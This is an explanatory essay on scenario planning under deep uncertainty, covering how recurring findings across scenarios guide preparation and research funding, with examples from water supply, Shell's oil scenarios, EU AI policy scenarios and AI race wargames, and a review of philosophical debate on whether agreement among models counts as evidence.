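# Using agreement across scenarios to decide what to prepare for and what research to fund

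## What the method is and where it came from

Scenario planning is a way of preparing for a future that nobody can forecast with confidence. Planners write several accounts of how things could go and test their plans against each. Some then look for events, needs or helpful actions that appear in most of the accounts. They treat these as candidates for preparation now or for research funding, even though nobody knows which account will come closest to the truth.

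Suppose the manager of a small coastal town's water company must plan for the next twenty years. The town draws nearly all its water from one river, through one treatment works. The manager's staff write four scenarios.

| Scenario | What happens | What the company then needs |
|---|---|---|
| Dry decades | Winter rain fails; in a hot August the river drops below the intake; farmers upstream go to court over water | Less leakage, a settlement with the farmers, two weeks of water from outside the river works |
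| Boom town | A factory and 9,000 residents arrive; in a hot August demand exceeds what the works can treat | A bigger works, more trained staff, two weeks of water from outside the river works |
| Spill | A chemical store leaks upstream; the company shuts the intake; residents stop trusting the tap | Rapid testing, a plan for informing the public, two weeks of water from outside the river works |
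| Storms | A flood cuts the power to the works and washes out the road | Flood walls, generators, two weeks of water from outside the river works |

All four scenarios require a second supply, each for a different reason, but none of the listed events occurs in all four. A hot August occurs in two.

A *scenario* is a consistent description of one way the future could go, not a prediction. A *contingency* is an event or condition that may or may not occur and that calls for a response. In this case, it is the river works falling short of demand for days on end. A *recurring finding* is an event, need or causal pattern that appears in several scenarios of a set. A *robust contingency* is one that still arises in most of the scenarios after planners have deliberately made them differ, so that preparing for it would help in most of them.

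### Events, needs and actions

It matters whether the thing that recurs is an event, a need or an action. A recurring event depends only on the outside world. If all four scenarios included a change of national government, for example, the water company could probably ignore it. A recurring need also depends on the company's own situation, since a town with three rivers might face the same droughts and spills and need nothing. A recurring action depends on costs and alternatives as well.

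Planners easily confuse recurring needs with recurring actions. The manager needs a second supply in all four scenarios, but that doesn't settle what to buy. The obvious remedy, a pipeline to the next valley, would work in Boom town, Spill and Storms but not in Dry decades, when the next valley is dry too. An action can also recur without a single need behind it. Repairing leaks stretches the river in Dry decades, postpones a bigger waterworks in Boom town, and saves on pumping in Spill and Storms.

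The pipeline is a *robust action* because it performs acceptably in most scenarios, though it may be the best in none. Leak repair is a *no-regret action* if its benefits exceed its costs in every scenario considered. A desalination plant would be a *hedge*, which costs money in most scenarios and limits the loss in a few. The manager would compare these actions in a *payoff table*, with actions as rows, scenarios as columns and the result of each pair in the cells. An action's *regret* in a given scenario is how much worse its result is than that of the best available action. If the pipeline leaves the town £6 million worse off in Dry decades than the desalination plant would have, its regret there is £6 million.

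Before filling in a payoff table, an analyst must have thought of every action worth considering and every contingency that matters to the outcome, as Helgeson (2018) points out in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*. Comparing scenarios to find needs that recur across them is one way to do that earlier work.

### Why look for agreement instead of a best guess

A scenario describes what could happen, which is a weaker claim than a forecast of what will happen or how likely it is. Scenarios are therefore much harder for events to refute, which is something of a weakness in the method.

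Planners accept the weakness because of how forecasts fail. Pierre Wack ran the business environment division of Royal Dutch/Shell's planning department from 1971 to 1981. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, argued that forecasts are dangerous because they are so often right. Forecasters assume that tomorrow will resemble today, so they miss the big shifts, when a company most needs warning. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. Marchau, Walker and colleagues (2019), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, describe the Channel Tunnel as a cautionary case. Most of the passenger forecasts left out low-cost airlines and the price cuts that ferry operators would make in response, and twenty years after opening in 1994 the tunnel still carried fewer passengers than forecast. Neither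 case shows that scenarios would have done better, but both show the risk of basing a large project on a single forecast.

*Deep uncertainty* means that the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of outcomes. The water manager faces all three problems, because her hydrologists dispute how the river responds to warming, nobody has a defensible probability for the spill, and farmers and residents disagree about how much a dry field matters.

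With probabilities she could follow standard decision theory: multiply the value *u* of an action in each scenario by that scenario's probability *p*, add up

*p*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*u*₂ + *p*₃*u*₃ + *p*₄*u*₄,

and take the action with the highest total. Without the *p*'s she has no total. But some conclusions survive without them. If an action reaches an acceptable level in every scenario, its weighted average reaches that level too, whatever the weights. The same goes for a need. If it arises in all four scenarios, it will arise, provided that the four between them cover everything that can happen.

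The guarantee depends heavily on that proviso, and it also fails if the need arises in most of the scenarios rather than all of them. If a need arises in three scenarios out of four, its chance of arising is one minus the probability of the fourth, which could be almost anything, not necessarily 75%. Getting from "most scenarios" to "probably" therefore takes a further argument about how the planners chose the set.

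There is a more practical reason for looking for agreement, which has to do with committees. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe two ways in which planning from a single prediction goes wrong: the participants argue over the projection and never reach the solutions, or they accept it and choose something that fails when the future turns out otherwise. People who will never agree on how dry the 2040s will be may still agree on an action that works either way. (Their own method, Robust Decision Making, tests plans against hundreds or thousands of computer-generated futures.)

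Marchau and colleagues say traditional scenario analysis, which uses a handful of scenarios, suits situations with a limited set of plausible futures and no probabilities for them. They think it is inadequate when there are very many plausible futures or when planners know only that they do not know, and they warn that the losses could be large if the assumed range of futures turns out to be wrong.

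### Kahn and Wack

The usual account, which SRI's *Scenario planning* repeats, credits the technique to Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation with close ties to the military. That account is probably too simple, since Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, list the French government and the US military beside RAND as users in the 1950s. Kahn did make the approach famous, with *On Thermonuclear War* in 1960 and *Thinking About the Unthinkable* in 1962. By then he had left RAND to co-found the Hudson Institute, according to INFORMS's *Herman Kahn at RAND*. The Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* recommends a wide range of plausible scenarios, not just the most probable or conventional ones, because history tends to produce events that most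 observers would have found implausible beforehand, and sometimes find implausible afterwards.

Shell began to look seriously at what scenarios have in common because its first attempts at scenarios were of little use. Wack, then at Shell's French company, knew of Kahn's work and tried it on two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open up its oil market. Combining two answers to each question gave four scenarios, which led to obvious strategies that contradicted one another. Four global scenarios in 1971 were no more useful to top management. The scenarios were consistent and covered a wide range, but nobody could use them to make decisions.

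The planners still learned from the failure. By studying how the uncertainties interacted, they found that some outcomes they had listed as uncertain were not really uncertain. Wack called these *predetermined elements*, meaning events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. His example was monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Once it has fallen, the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later and Benares two days after that. Every scenario for Benares the following week would therefore include the flood.

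One good reason for a finding to recur is that its cause lies in the past, while the scenarios differ only about the future. Shell's own work shows how hard it is to tell this reason apart from others. Two findings held in all four of its 1971 scenarios. The first was that Iran's oil reserves fell quickly relative to its yearly production, from which the planners inferred that Iran would stop expanding output and push for higher prices. The second was that the producing governments took a larger share of oil revenue after a renegotiation due in 1975. The two findings look alike on a chart, but the planners had assumed the second in every scenario, so its recurrence is no evidence that it would happen. They had calculated the first using different levels of demand, and it held at each level.

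By 1973 Wack's team treated the coming oil disruption as predetermined. In their view, prices would rise and producers would hold back output whatever else happened, but the date, the size and the reactions were still open. In the Ganges example the rain had already fallen, whereas the oil shock depended on what governments would choose to do. Wack's definition covers the oil shock only because it includes the words "or that almost certainly will occur", which allow a confident forecast to enter every scenario as if it were a fact. Burt and Wright leave these words out when they quote him in *Pre-determined elements in the business environment*.

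Wack gave reasons for his confidence. He wrote that only two developments could delay the shock, either a discovery on the scale of the Middle East in a country happy to spend the revenue, or consuming countries seizing producers. He also built a scenario in which nothing much changed and showed what it required, including large finds in every oil province at once. Shell's staff gave each province about a 30% chance, so if the finds were independent, the chance of large finds in just three provinces would be below 3%. He added "phantom" scenarios, in which the shock came five or fifteen years late, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early. The shock came in the autumn of 1973, two years before the date in his 1972 scenarios. This is Wack's own account, written more than a decade later, and hindsight may have made it neater.

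### Keeping options open, and having no regrets

Operational researchers came at the problem from the side of actions. Gupta and Rosenhead (1968), in *Robustness in Sequential Investment Decisions*, started from the fact that a long-range investment plan is a string of separate investments spread over years, so that the scheme that looks best today may look poor before anyone has finished it. What should a planner commit to first? Rosenhead's answer was to score a first decision by what it leaves possible. As Rosenhead (2013), in *Robustness Analysis*, defines it, the robustness of a first decision *dᵢ* is

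*n*(*Sᵢ*) / *n*(*S*),

where *S* is the set of all acceptable options at the end of the planning period, *Sᵢ* is the part of that set still compatible with *dᵢ*, and *n* counts the members. Suppose the water company's engineers can name ten acceptable networks for twenty years from now. If buying land for a reservoir leaves seven of them within reach, it scores 0.7. If starting on the desalination plant leaves four, it scores 0.4.

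The score measures flexibility, so "robust" has a different meaning here than in "robust action", which is an action that performs acceptably across scenarios. The basic ratio covers a single future, though the Institute for Manufacturing's *Robustness Analysis* also recommends it for several. Because the ratio is only a count, it gives a barely acceptable network the same weight as an excellent one, and an engineer who lists one network as three slight variants will change the result. An early comment, *Robustness and Optimality as Criteria for Decisions*, describes Rosenhead's proposal as a supplementary criterion, which seems right.

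*Strategy Under Uncertainty* (Courtney, Kirkland and Viguerie, 1997) brought the phrase "no-regret" to a wide management audience, though the phrase may be older. The paper sorts strategic moves by how their payoff varies across scenarios. Big bets win heavily in some scenarios and lose heavily in others. Options are modest first investments, such as a pilot trial or a technology licence, that a company can scale up or drop later. No-regrets moves pay off in every scenario. The paper's examples are cutting costs and gathering intelligence on competitors.

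No one can check that an action will be worthwhile "whatever happens", so the definition above requires only that its benefits exceed its costs in every scenario *considered*. Cutting costs, for example, looks safe until one of the scenarios is a surge in demand that the company no longer has the spare staff to meet. Limiting the claim to the scenarios considered at least shows where it could fail.

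### The steps in order

Together, these ideas form a procedure that planners have used in fields as different as water supply and AI governance, the latter at Convergence Analysis.

1. Vary the scenarios, in their causes as well as in how bad things get.
2. Compare them, recording events, needs and actions separately. With thousands of simulated futures, planners use *scenario discovery*, a statistical search for the conditions under which a plan fails.
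3. Test for independence. Does a finding recur because different causes lead to it, or because someone wrote the same assumption into every scenario, as with Shell's 1975 renegotiation?
4. Evaluate actions in each scenario, including the ones where the favourite does badly.
5. Prepare for the robust contingencies, which for the water company might mean tanker contracts and a rehearsal.
6. Fund research according to its *value of information*, the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. A survey of the next valley's groundwater is worth paying for if the result could change the choice between pipeline and desalination plant.
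7. Monitor. A *signpost* is an indicator that planners watch to learn which scenario is unfolding, such as the river's level on the first of June. A *trigger* is the value at which a prepared response starts, here the level at which the company calls in the tankers.

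## Building the scenarios and recording what recurs

The first two steps, varying the scenarios and comparing them, determine much of what the later steps can find. When a need appears in every scenario, a planner may have learned something about the world, or only about the people who wrote the scenarios.

### Two axes and four corners

The simplest way to build a set of scenarios is to choose two uncertainties and two possible answers to each, as Wack first tried in France. Planners usually choose extreme answers and draw the four scenarios as the corners of a square. If the water company's staff chose rainfall and demand as their uncertainties, they would get a dry growing town, a dry shrinking town, a wet growing town and a wet shrinking town.

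The staff made their list by thinking of four kinds of trouble, and they left out some combinations in the grid. They have no scenario in which the drought and the factory arrive together, which would be the company's worst case. They also have none in which residents leave while the river stays full. In that scenario, only spills and storms would justify a second supply.

An axis can have more than two positions. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, sketches a grid with three positions on each axis. One axis is whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, will arrive in about five years, in about twenty, or no time soon. The other is how hard it will be to make such systems safe. The grid is useful because the answers interact, which a government would miss if it considered each uncertainty alone.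 For example, it might generally prefer that AGI arrive in twenty years rather than five, because it would have longer to prepare, but prefer five if safety turned out to be easy, because the benefits would come sooner.

A board can take in four or nine scenarios in one meeting. But the author must still decide everything that is not on an axis, and will tend to decide it the same way in each scenario.

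### From 486 combinations to 15 million

Each further uncertainty multiplies the set. If the parameters have *n*₁, *n*₂, … *nₖ* possible values, the number of combinations is

*n*₁ × *n*₂ × … × *nₖ*.

Convergence Analysis thinks that people can reason directly through all the combinations of about four to six parameters at most.

Hua and Belfield reached that limit when they asked whether EU competition law would remain enforceable as AI develops. An early version of their argument, on Verfassungsblog, starts from how little experts agree about where AI is going. Their full paper has five variables. The first four are which input matters most to progress, how fast progress is, what the systems can do, and how many companies or states are at the front. Each of these has three values. The fifth has six values and covers whether those leaders are companies or states and whether they compete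 or cooperate. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 combinations.

Hua and Belfield judged competition law against each variable separately, which meant considering 18 values instead of all 486 combinations. This misses anything that happens only when two values occur together. For example, having just three leading companies may be tolerable if they compete but a serious problem if they cooperate.

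Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) faced a much larger version of the problem in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence*. They list 14 parameters, ranging from the technical design of future AI to how far companies coordinate on safety standards, with 47 values in total. Convergence Analysis puts the number of combinations at 15,116,544, which would take almost 29 years to consider at one minute each, without breaks.

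Planners use *morphological analysis* to reduce the number of possible scenarios. They list the parameters and the possible values of each, form every combination, and then remove those containing a pair of values that cannot occur together. Nine yes-or-no parameters give 512 combinations, and a single impossible pair removes 128 of them.

Some methods grade how well values fit together instead of only allowing or forbidding a pair. The Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5 technical synopsis of results* (2025) describes one such model of global crises. It has 11 descriptors of the world in 2040, with 45 possible states in total, which combine into 4.05 million scenarios. Using a technique called *cross-impact balance analysis*, the researchers scored how strongly each state promotes or inhibits the others, and a computer program added up the scores. Suppose a scenario for the water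 company combined dry summers, cheap water and light use by farmers. If dry summers and cheap water together scored −3 for light use and +3 for heavy use, the program would drop the scenario because those conditions favour heavy use. Very few of the 4.05 million scenarios pass this test.

Kilian and colleagues used expert forecasts to cut fifteen million possible scenarios to four. They surveyed specialists in the public and private sectors about likelihood and impact, then computed the four scenarios that best match the clusters in the answers: "balancing act", "accelerating change", "shadow intelligent networks" and "emergence". Convergence Analysis points out that these scenarios are only as predictive as the forecasts behind them. The method therefore still relies on forecasts, which scenarios were meant to replace. Something that recurs in all four may do so because most respondents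 expected it.

Planners can also build scenarios by having people act them out. Teams play governments or companies, a facilitator decides the results of their moves, and each game produces one scenario. Players can do things that the author of a grid would not have thought of. After many games, the facilitators compare what happened, though all the games used roughly the same rules.

### What every scenario takes for granted

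Whatever the authors hold fixed will recur in every scenario they write, as the 1975 renegotiation did in Shell's. This is the main trap in the method, and careful people fall into it because an unquestioned premise is hard to see. In the water company's table, all four scenarios call for exactly two weeks of water from outside the river works. A drought, a boom, a spill and a flood are unlikely to all stop the works from meeting demand for the same length of time, since a spill might pass in four days and a drought might last ten weeks. Somebody probably chose two weeks once and copied it down the column.

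The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, has published in unusual detail how it built its AI scenarios. CFG started with 25 parameters and kept nine, choosing ones that would matter to decisions and that did not simply cause or follow from one another. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents at least triple the speed of AI research, and listed every combination of answers. Staff then discarded the combinations they thought inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten narratives.

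After further revision, CFG arrived at the five scenarios in *The future of AI*, each with two endings. In Plateau, AI runs into technical limits. In Big AI, a few companies dominate. In Arms Race, the United States and China compete for strategic advantage, and in Diplomacy, a serious incident leads governments to cooperate. In Takeoff, AI systems automate their own improvement. CFG considered giving the scenarios probabilities but decided not to.

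Consistency accounts for only part of the reduction. The four exclusions that CFG describes would leave 210 of the 512 combinations, and reducing those to ten required judging which stories differed enough to be worth telling.

One of the four had nothing to do with consistency. Open-weight models are AI systems that anyone can download and run. CFG left out the case in which powerful open-weight models exist and large-scale misuse does not follow, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers and the set had to stay small. That is a defensible way to choose what to write about. But a reader who then noticed that powerful open models always seem to bring a need for defences against misuse would only be rediscovering the filter. (One ending of Plateau comes close to the missing case. Open models are everywhere and the feared catastrophe does not happen, but companies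 release only older or smaller ones.)

Another exclusion implicitly assumes that a clear front-runner would be American. Unless there is an international safety agreement, CFG rules out any world with both a clear front-runner, at least a year ahead of every other developer, and an American lead over China of less than a year, because it treats these as contradictory. They are contradictory if the front-runner is American. But if a Chinese developer were a year ahead of everyone, both descriptions would be true, at least if being behind counts as a lead of less than a year. The rule removes that world, so nobody can learn from the remaining combinations what Europe would need in it.

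CFG also ruled out an arms race without automated AI research, so every lesson from its arms races is partly a lesson about automated research. Some of its scenarios share the same opening until an event separates them, and any premise in that opening recurs automatically. In all five scenarios, the projections of computing power start from growth of between 2.5 and 3.5 times a year, so if growing demand for computing power appears in all five, it comes from that assumption.

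The remedy is to list the fixed premises and then, for each recurring finding, ask which premise the finding depends on. The planner writes a version of the scenario in which that premise is false. CFG did this at least once. Its early drafts assumed that a state-backed race would end in acute conflict. Some outside experts who read them thought a long, wary standoff was also plausible, so CFG wrote both endings. Without the second ending, planners comparing arms races would have found war in all of them.

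Testing every combination of premises again produces too many versions. Four scenarios with six yes-or-no premises each have 4 × 2⁶ = 256 versions in total. Changing one premise at a time in each scenario adds only 24 versions, which a small team could at least sketch, but this would not show which findings disappear only when two premises fail together.

### Filling in the matrix

To record what recurs, planners draw a table with a row for each finding and a column for each scenario. A tick in a cell isn't enough, because the table should show whether something in the scenario causes the finding, the author assumed it, the scenario contradicts it, or the scenario doesn't mention it. Omissions cause the most trouble because they can be mistaken for evidence against a finding. For example, the Spill scenario leaves out farmers because its author was thinking about chemicals, so the omission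 doesn't show that farmers would be content.

Someone also has to decide when two findings are the same. A workable rule is that two needs are the same if a single preparation would meet both. Flood walls and rapid testing are both "emergency measures", but no single purchase provides both, so they get separate rows. Dry decades and Storms both create a need for outside water, but neither the pipeline nor tankers would meet it in both scenarios. The pipeline fails in the drought, and tankers fail in the flood because the road has gone. The four needs belong in one row only if a single preparation, such as a large enough store of treated water inside the town, would meet all of them.

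Planners should write these rules down before they compare the scenarios. Once they see a row with only one empty cell, they will be tempted to widen the definition to fill it.

Two people should then fill in the matrix separately, preferably people who did not write the scenarios. The share of cells on which they agree flatters them, because two coders who tick nearly everything will agree often by chance. A standard correction is Cohen's kappa,

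κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*),

where *pₒ* is the share of cells on which they agree and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance. Take ten findings and four scenarios, which make 40 cells, and suppose that the coders agree on 34 of them, or 85%. If each marks a finding as present in 80% of cells, chance alone would give 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% agreement. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.53, so the coders got only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The six disputed cells are where they should look for a badly worded finding. Even a kappa of 1 would show only that both people read the scenarios in the same way, which has no bearing on whether the scenarios are any good.

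Careful coding cannot rescue a finding that is too vague. The more abstract the wording, the more scenarios it fits:

| Wording of the finding | Scenarios | What the manager can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The company needs more resilience | 4 of 4 | Nothing in particular |
| The company needs water from outside the river works | 4 of 4 | Compare stores, wells, tankers and pipelines |
| The company needs ten weeks of outside water in summer | 1 of 4 | Decide the size of a desalination plant |
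| The company needs a settlement with the farmers upstream | 1 of 4 | Open talks, or wait |

"More resilience" recurs in every scenario because it is hard to imagine one in which a water company would need less of it. One useful way to test a finding is to ask whether anyone can describe a plausible future in which it would be false, and name something the company would stop buying if it were true. But if every finding specifies a date and a pipe diameter, none will recur. The right level of detail is usually the one at which somebody has to make a decision. For the manager that is the second row, since she has to choose a kind of supply before she chooses its size.

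CFG's takeaways from its five scenarios show how easily the wording becomes too general. CFG calls for resilience in cybersecurity, economic structures, information and institutions, which leaves out very little. It also reports rapid transformation across its scenarios whatever AI capabilities it assumes. Yet in its Plateau scenario, CFG assumes that businesses take years to adopt AI for complex work and that the promised transformation comes incrementally. Both can be true only if "rapid transformation" is broad enough to include fairly slow change.

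### Twenty policies for Europe

CFG then used the scenarios to choose policies. *AI Preparedness* recommends twenty policies to EU institutions and national governments, and says that each performs well in all five scenarios.

CFG began with a longlist of over forty candidate policies, taken mainly from its scenario work and from a paper on Europe and AGI that its researchers had written with RAND Europe and several universities, with some added from other literature. Seven CFG staff members then independently scored each policy's urgency, political tractability and difficulty from 1 to 3, and noted the scenarios in which it would be especially valuable or might backfire. They also gave their overall confidence in each policy and voted for a personal top ten. CFG kept the twenty that performed strongly across the scenarios, giving extra weight to confidence and top-ten votes. It flagged a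 policy as potentially controversial, but did not automatically reject it, if three or more evaluators saw significant downside risks in particular scenarios or thought its value depended heavily on which future came about.

CFG's notes on five of the twenty can be set out as a matrix, in its own terms:

| Policy | Plateau | Big AI | Arms Race | Diplomacy | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified EU capital markets | Valuable, less urgent | Critical | Critical | Important | Essential |
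| AI safety science | Valuable, lower urgency | Important | Critical | Highly valuable | Essential |
| Technology for verifying AI agreements | Less immediately demanded | Moderate value | Essential | Essential | Important |
| A "CERN for AI" (a joint international laboratory) | Still valuable | Important | Critical | Critical | Highly valuable |
| Partnership with middle powers such as Japan | Valuable | Critical | Essential | Important | Moderate value |

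The rows show that verification matters much more if rival powers need to trust each other than if AI stalls, and that partnerships are worth less in a takeoff because diplomats cannot keep up. But no cell is unfavourable, even though CFG warns that a policy can be essential in one future and counterproductive in another. The scoring rubric also has no scale for robustness, so a reader cannot tell whether "critical" outranks "essential".

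An outsider might have found an unfavourable cell. CFG's plan for capital markets would let pension funds put more money into venture capital. In one ending of CFG's own Plateau scenario, AI shares plunge and start-ups' funding rounds collapse. Future pensioners would probably not consider the policy valuable in that case.

The choice of evaluators may have affected the result. There were seven, and a danger was flagged only if at least three of them saw it. If each evaluator had an independent 30% chance of noticing a real danger, at least three would notice it only about 35% of the time. But colleagues do not notice things independently. All seven worked for the organisation that had written the scenarios and helped to write much of the longlist, so they probably shared some blind spots, which combining their judgments would not remove.

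The preselected candidates probably matter more. CFG's first criterion for keeping a policy was that it contribute meaningfully across several futures, so CFG was almost certain to find that the surviving policies do well across several futures. The twenty or so rejected candidates would be better evidence. If most of them failed badly in some scenario, the scenarios helped screen out weak policies. If they lost because few evaluators put them in a top ten, the list mainly reflects what seven people at CFG already favoured.

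More abstract candidates also have an advantage. One of the twenty is a single optional set of company rules for the whole EU, which is specific enough that it could fail in some scenarios. Another is to reduce dependencies in energy, materials and security, which is so broad that it would suit almost any future.

CFG is also inconsistent about which policies are very urgent. Its summary and conclusion each list six, but only four appear in both. The other two are hiring AI experts into government and making AI models harder to misuse in the summary, and simpler digital regulation and more leverage over semiconductors in the conclusion. CFG also tells governments not to pick and choose among the policies, because they work as a system and leaving some out undermines the whole. But its evaluators judged each policy separately, and CFG concedes that its method doesn't capture how the policies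 depend on one another. The claim that they work as a system therefore needs other evidence.

A government could still reasonably start from the twenty policies, which are the considered priorities of a knowledgeable group, checked against five futures. But it would be a mistake to treat them as findings from the scenarios.

A larger panel from outside would help with some of these problems. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated how likely each AI risk on a list was to cause different levels of harm over five years, under two scenarios. The list came from a repository that had combined 74 earlier frameworks, so neither the risks nor the experts came from a single office. Outside panels have their own biases, since people choose whether to answer. In the two recruitment channels where the researchers could keep count, 163 of the 826 people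 invited finished the survey. Two scenarios are also too few to show much about what recurs, however many people rate them.

### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Role-play seems to avoid this problem, because the players decide what happens, not the authors. Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game about a race to build advanced AI. Two teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides up its research effort, partly in secret, and the facilitator then resolves all the moves together. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes twelve clusters of recurring patterns, drawn from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. For example, companies race one another and neglect safety in private, governments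 react late, agreements break down, and spying is widespread.

The forty-three scenarios agree on a good deal, but some of the recurring patterns follow closely from the rules of the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the rule behind most of the patterns. They designed the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early, so it is not very surprising that governments usually end up reacting to problems. American elections disrupt long-term strategy, and the rules require an election every two turns, with a dice roll helping to decide the result. Full nationalisation of AI companies works better in China than in the West, but facilitators make American players pass extra checks when they try it.

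Other patterns come more from the players. Players on the Chinese government and company teams tended to sit together and plan as one, though the facilitators had introduced them as separate teams. No team delayed launching the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game and many of the players knew and cared about AI safety. This is probably the most informative result of the 43 games, but the game may have encouraged it, because the rules reward winning and players who launch on the last turn don't have to live with the consequences.

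The three people who ran the games also coded them for patterns. All three had helped design the game, and they wrote the paper with Alexander Saeri, who had run none of the games. As a precaution, Saeri gave each facilitator notes on only their own games, and each listed patterns separately before the three met to group them. But they had been sharing lessons for years, and they acknowledge that their reflections are not independent. They had filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games. For the rest they relied on memory, helped in some cases by reports to clients.

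The paper describes most of the patterns with words such as "usually" and "in quite a few games", so a reader cannot tell whether something happened in 15 games or 35. The facilitators' forms included ratings for eleven themes, such as military threats and competition for researchers. For 17 games, these forms provided most of the data needed for a matrix.

The 43 games are closer to one model that the facilitators ran 43 times, with different players and dice, than to 43 separate scenarios. Repeating the game this way is a fair way to learn how people behave under a given set of rules, but learning whether a pattern would hold under different rules requires changing them. The designers changed the rules in 2023 by adding a "policy tree" based on recent research into governing advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left the games that used it out of their analysis. Comparing those games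 with the other 43 could have shown whether governments still react late when they have better policies to choose from.

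## When agreement between scenarios is evidence

If the facilitators of Intelligence Rising had changed the rules and governments in the game had still reacted late, would that have been good evidence that real governments will react late? Scientists face the same problem with simplified models, and they and philosophers have argued about it since the 1960s, mostly using examples from ecology and climate science. Much of the argument also applies to scenarios, though agreement between scenarios turns out to be weaker evidence than agreement between models.

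### The intersection of independent lies

In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) pointed out that a faithful model of how several species live and evolve together might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, many of which would take a lifetime each. Biologists therefore simplify, but then often can't tell whether a result comes from the biology or the simplification. Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that share one biological assumption but simplify in different ways, and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". If the models still lead to similar results, Levins called the shared result a robust theorem, because it probably doesn't depend on the details of any one model.

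One of Levins's examples is that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a wide range of conditions. He derived this from a model with two distinct habitats and from another with a continuous range of them. Both models left out genetics and were used only to find the population that would do best, so he added a third model, of one gene with two variants, which gave a similar result.

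He also described a case in which agreement misled. A standard equation for population growth is

d*x*/d*t* = *rx*(*K* − *x*)/*K*,

where *x* is the size of the population, *r* its growth rate and *K* the size that the environment can support. Biologists can derive from it that fast-growing species have smaller populations on average. Another biologist, Leigh, had reached the same conclusion from a quite different model, with many predators and prey and no *K*. Levins still rejected it, because both results had the same explanation. In both models a high *r* makes a population crash faster as well as grow faster, which nobody had intended *r* to mean. Adding a term −*px* for extra predation even reverses the result, since the population then settles at *K*(1 − *p*/*r*), which rises with *r*.

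Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected to the whole approach. If scientists know that at least one of their models is true, whatever all the models imply must be true. But if all the models are false, or nobody knows whether any is true, their agreement guarantees nothing. Scientists use the method because all their models are simplified, so it seems to fail where they need it. Bycroft (2010), in *Going Outside the Model*, thinks Orzack and Sober's real complaint was about how to ensure that the models are independent.

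Their first objection applies to scenarios. Read as complete stories, the water company's four scenarios are all false, because no future will match any of them in detail. If the manager instead reads them as four broad kinds of future, one of them may well come about, but she would then have to show that every dry future requires outside water, and the staff wrote only one dry scenario.

Weisberg (2006), in *Robustness Analysis* (Rosenhead used the same title for a different method), answered by claiming less for agreement. His example is a model of prey *V* and predators *P*:

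d*V*/d*t* = *rV* − *aVP*

d*P*/d*t* = *baVP* − *mP*

Here *r* is the growth rate of the prey, *m* the death rate of the predators, *a* the rate at which predators catch prey, and *b* the rate at which they turn catches into offspring. Setting both equations to zero gives the average populations of predators, *P* = *r*/*a*, and prey, *V* = *m*/(*ab*), so there are *rb*/*m* predators for each prey animal. A pesticide that kills both species lowers *r* and raises *m*, which reduces the number of predators per prey animal. The pesticide has the same effect if the modeller limits how many prey the land can support or how much a predator can eat, although these changes remove other features of the model.

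Weisberg concludes only that if predators and prey control each other's numbers in this way, then, other things being equal, a general pesticide will favour the prey. Agreement among the models helps researchers find this conditional statement, but they have to study a particular lake to learn whether it applies there.

The water manager can use her scenarios in the same way. They suggest that *if* a town takes nearly all its water from one river through one treatment works, it will be short of water whenever any of several unrelated things goes wrong. She can tell without scenarios that her town fits this description. This is probably the safest use of agreement between scenarios, because the planner can check the condition by observation. The agreement doesn't show how likely any of those things is to go wrong.

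### Why scenarios are not like bathroom scales

Planners usually want to conclude that something is likely because many scenarios include it, and climate scientists have often reasoned in a similar way. For *What does it mean when climate models agree?*, Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton searched six leading climate journals from 1990 onwards and found 118 articles whose authors relied on agreement between models for confidence in their results. They found no discussion in the field of how independent the models would have to be for their agreement to justify that confidence. They point out that nobody is surprised when two very similar microscopes show the same thing on the same slide.

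In *When Climate Models Agree*, Parker (2011) asked whether agreement between models shows that a prediction about the future climate is likely to be true, justifies significantly more confidence in it, or makes the evidence for it more secure. She concluded that none of the arguments she examined worked for the climate models of the time. The predictions could still have been right, and observed climate change and studies of past climates also supported the basic forecast of warming.

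Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argues that agreement between models, even independent ones, isn't evidence in the same way as agreement between measuring instruments. Suppose a woman steps on several bathroom scales from different manufacturers, and each shows 300 pounds. Any one scale could be faulty, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if they all gave the same wrong number. If she does weigh 300 pounds, the agreement is no coincidence, because her weight causes every reading. Models have no such causal connection with what they describe. A future drought doesn't cause a climate model to show a drought, so the truth of a prediction doesn't by itself explain why the models agree on it.

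Harris mainly disputes an argument that Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni made in 2010. They considered models that share a core assumption and differ in the false assumptions that make the mathematics manageable. They argued that agreement between such models should raise confidence if the results are independent, meaning that for someone who already knows whether the result is true, learning that one model gives it should not change how strongly she expects it from the next. Harris replies that the results can't be independent in this way, because once the first model has given the result, anyone who knows that the second shares its core assumption will expect the same result from it.

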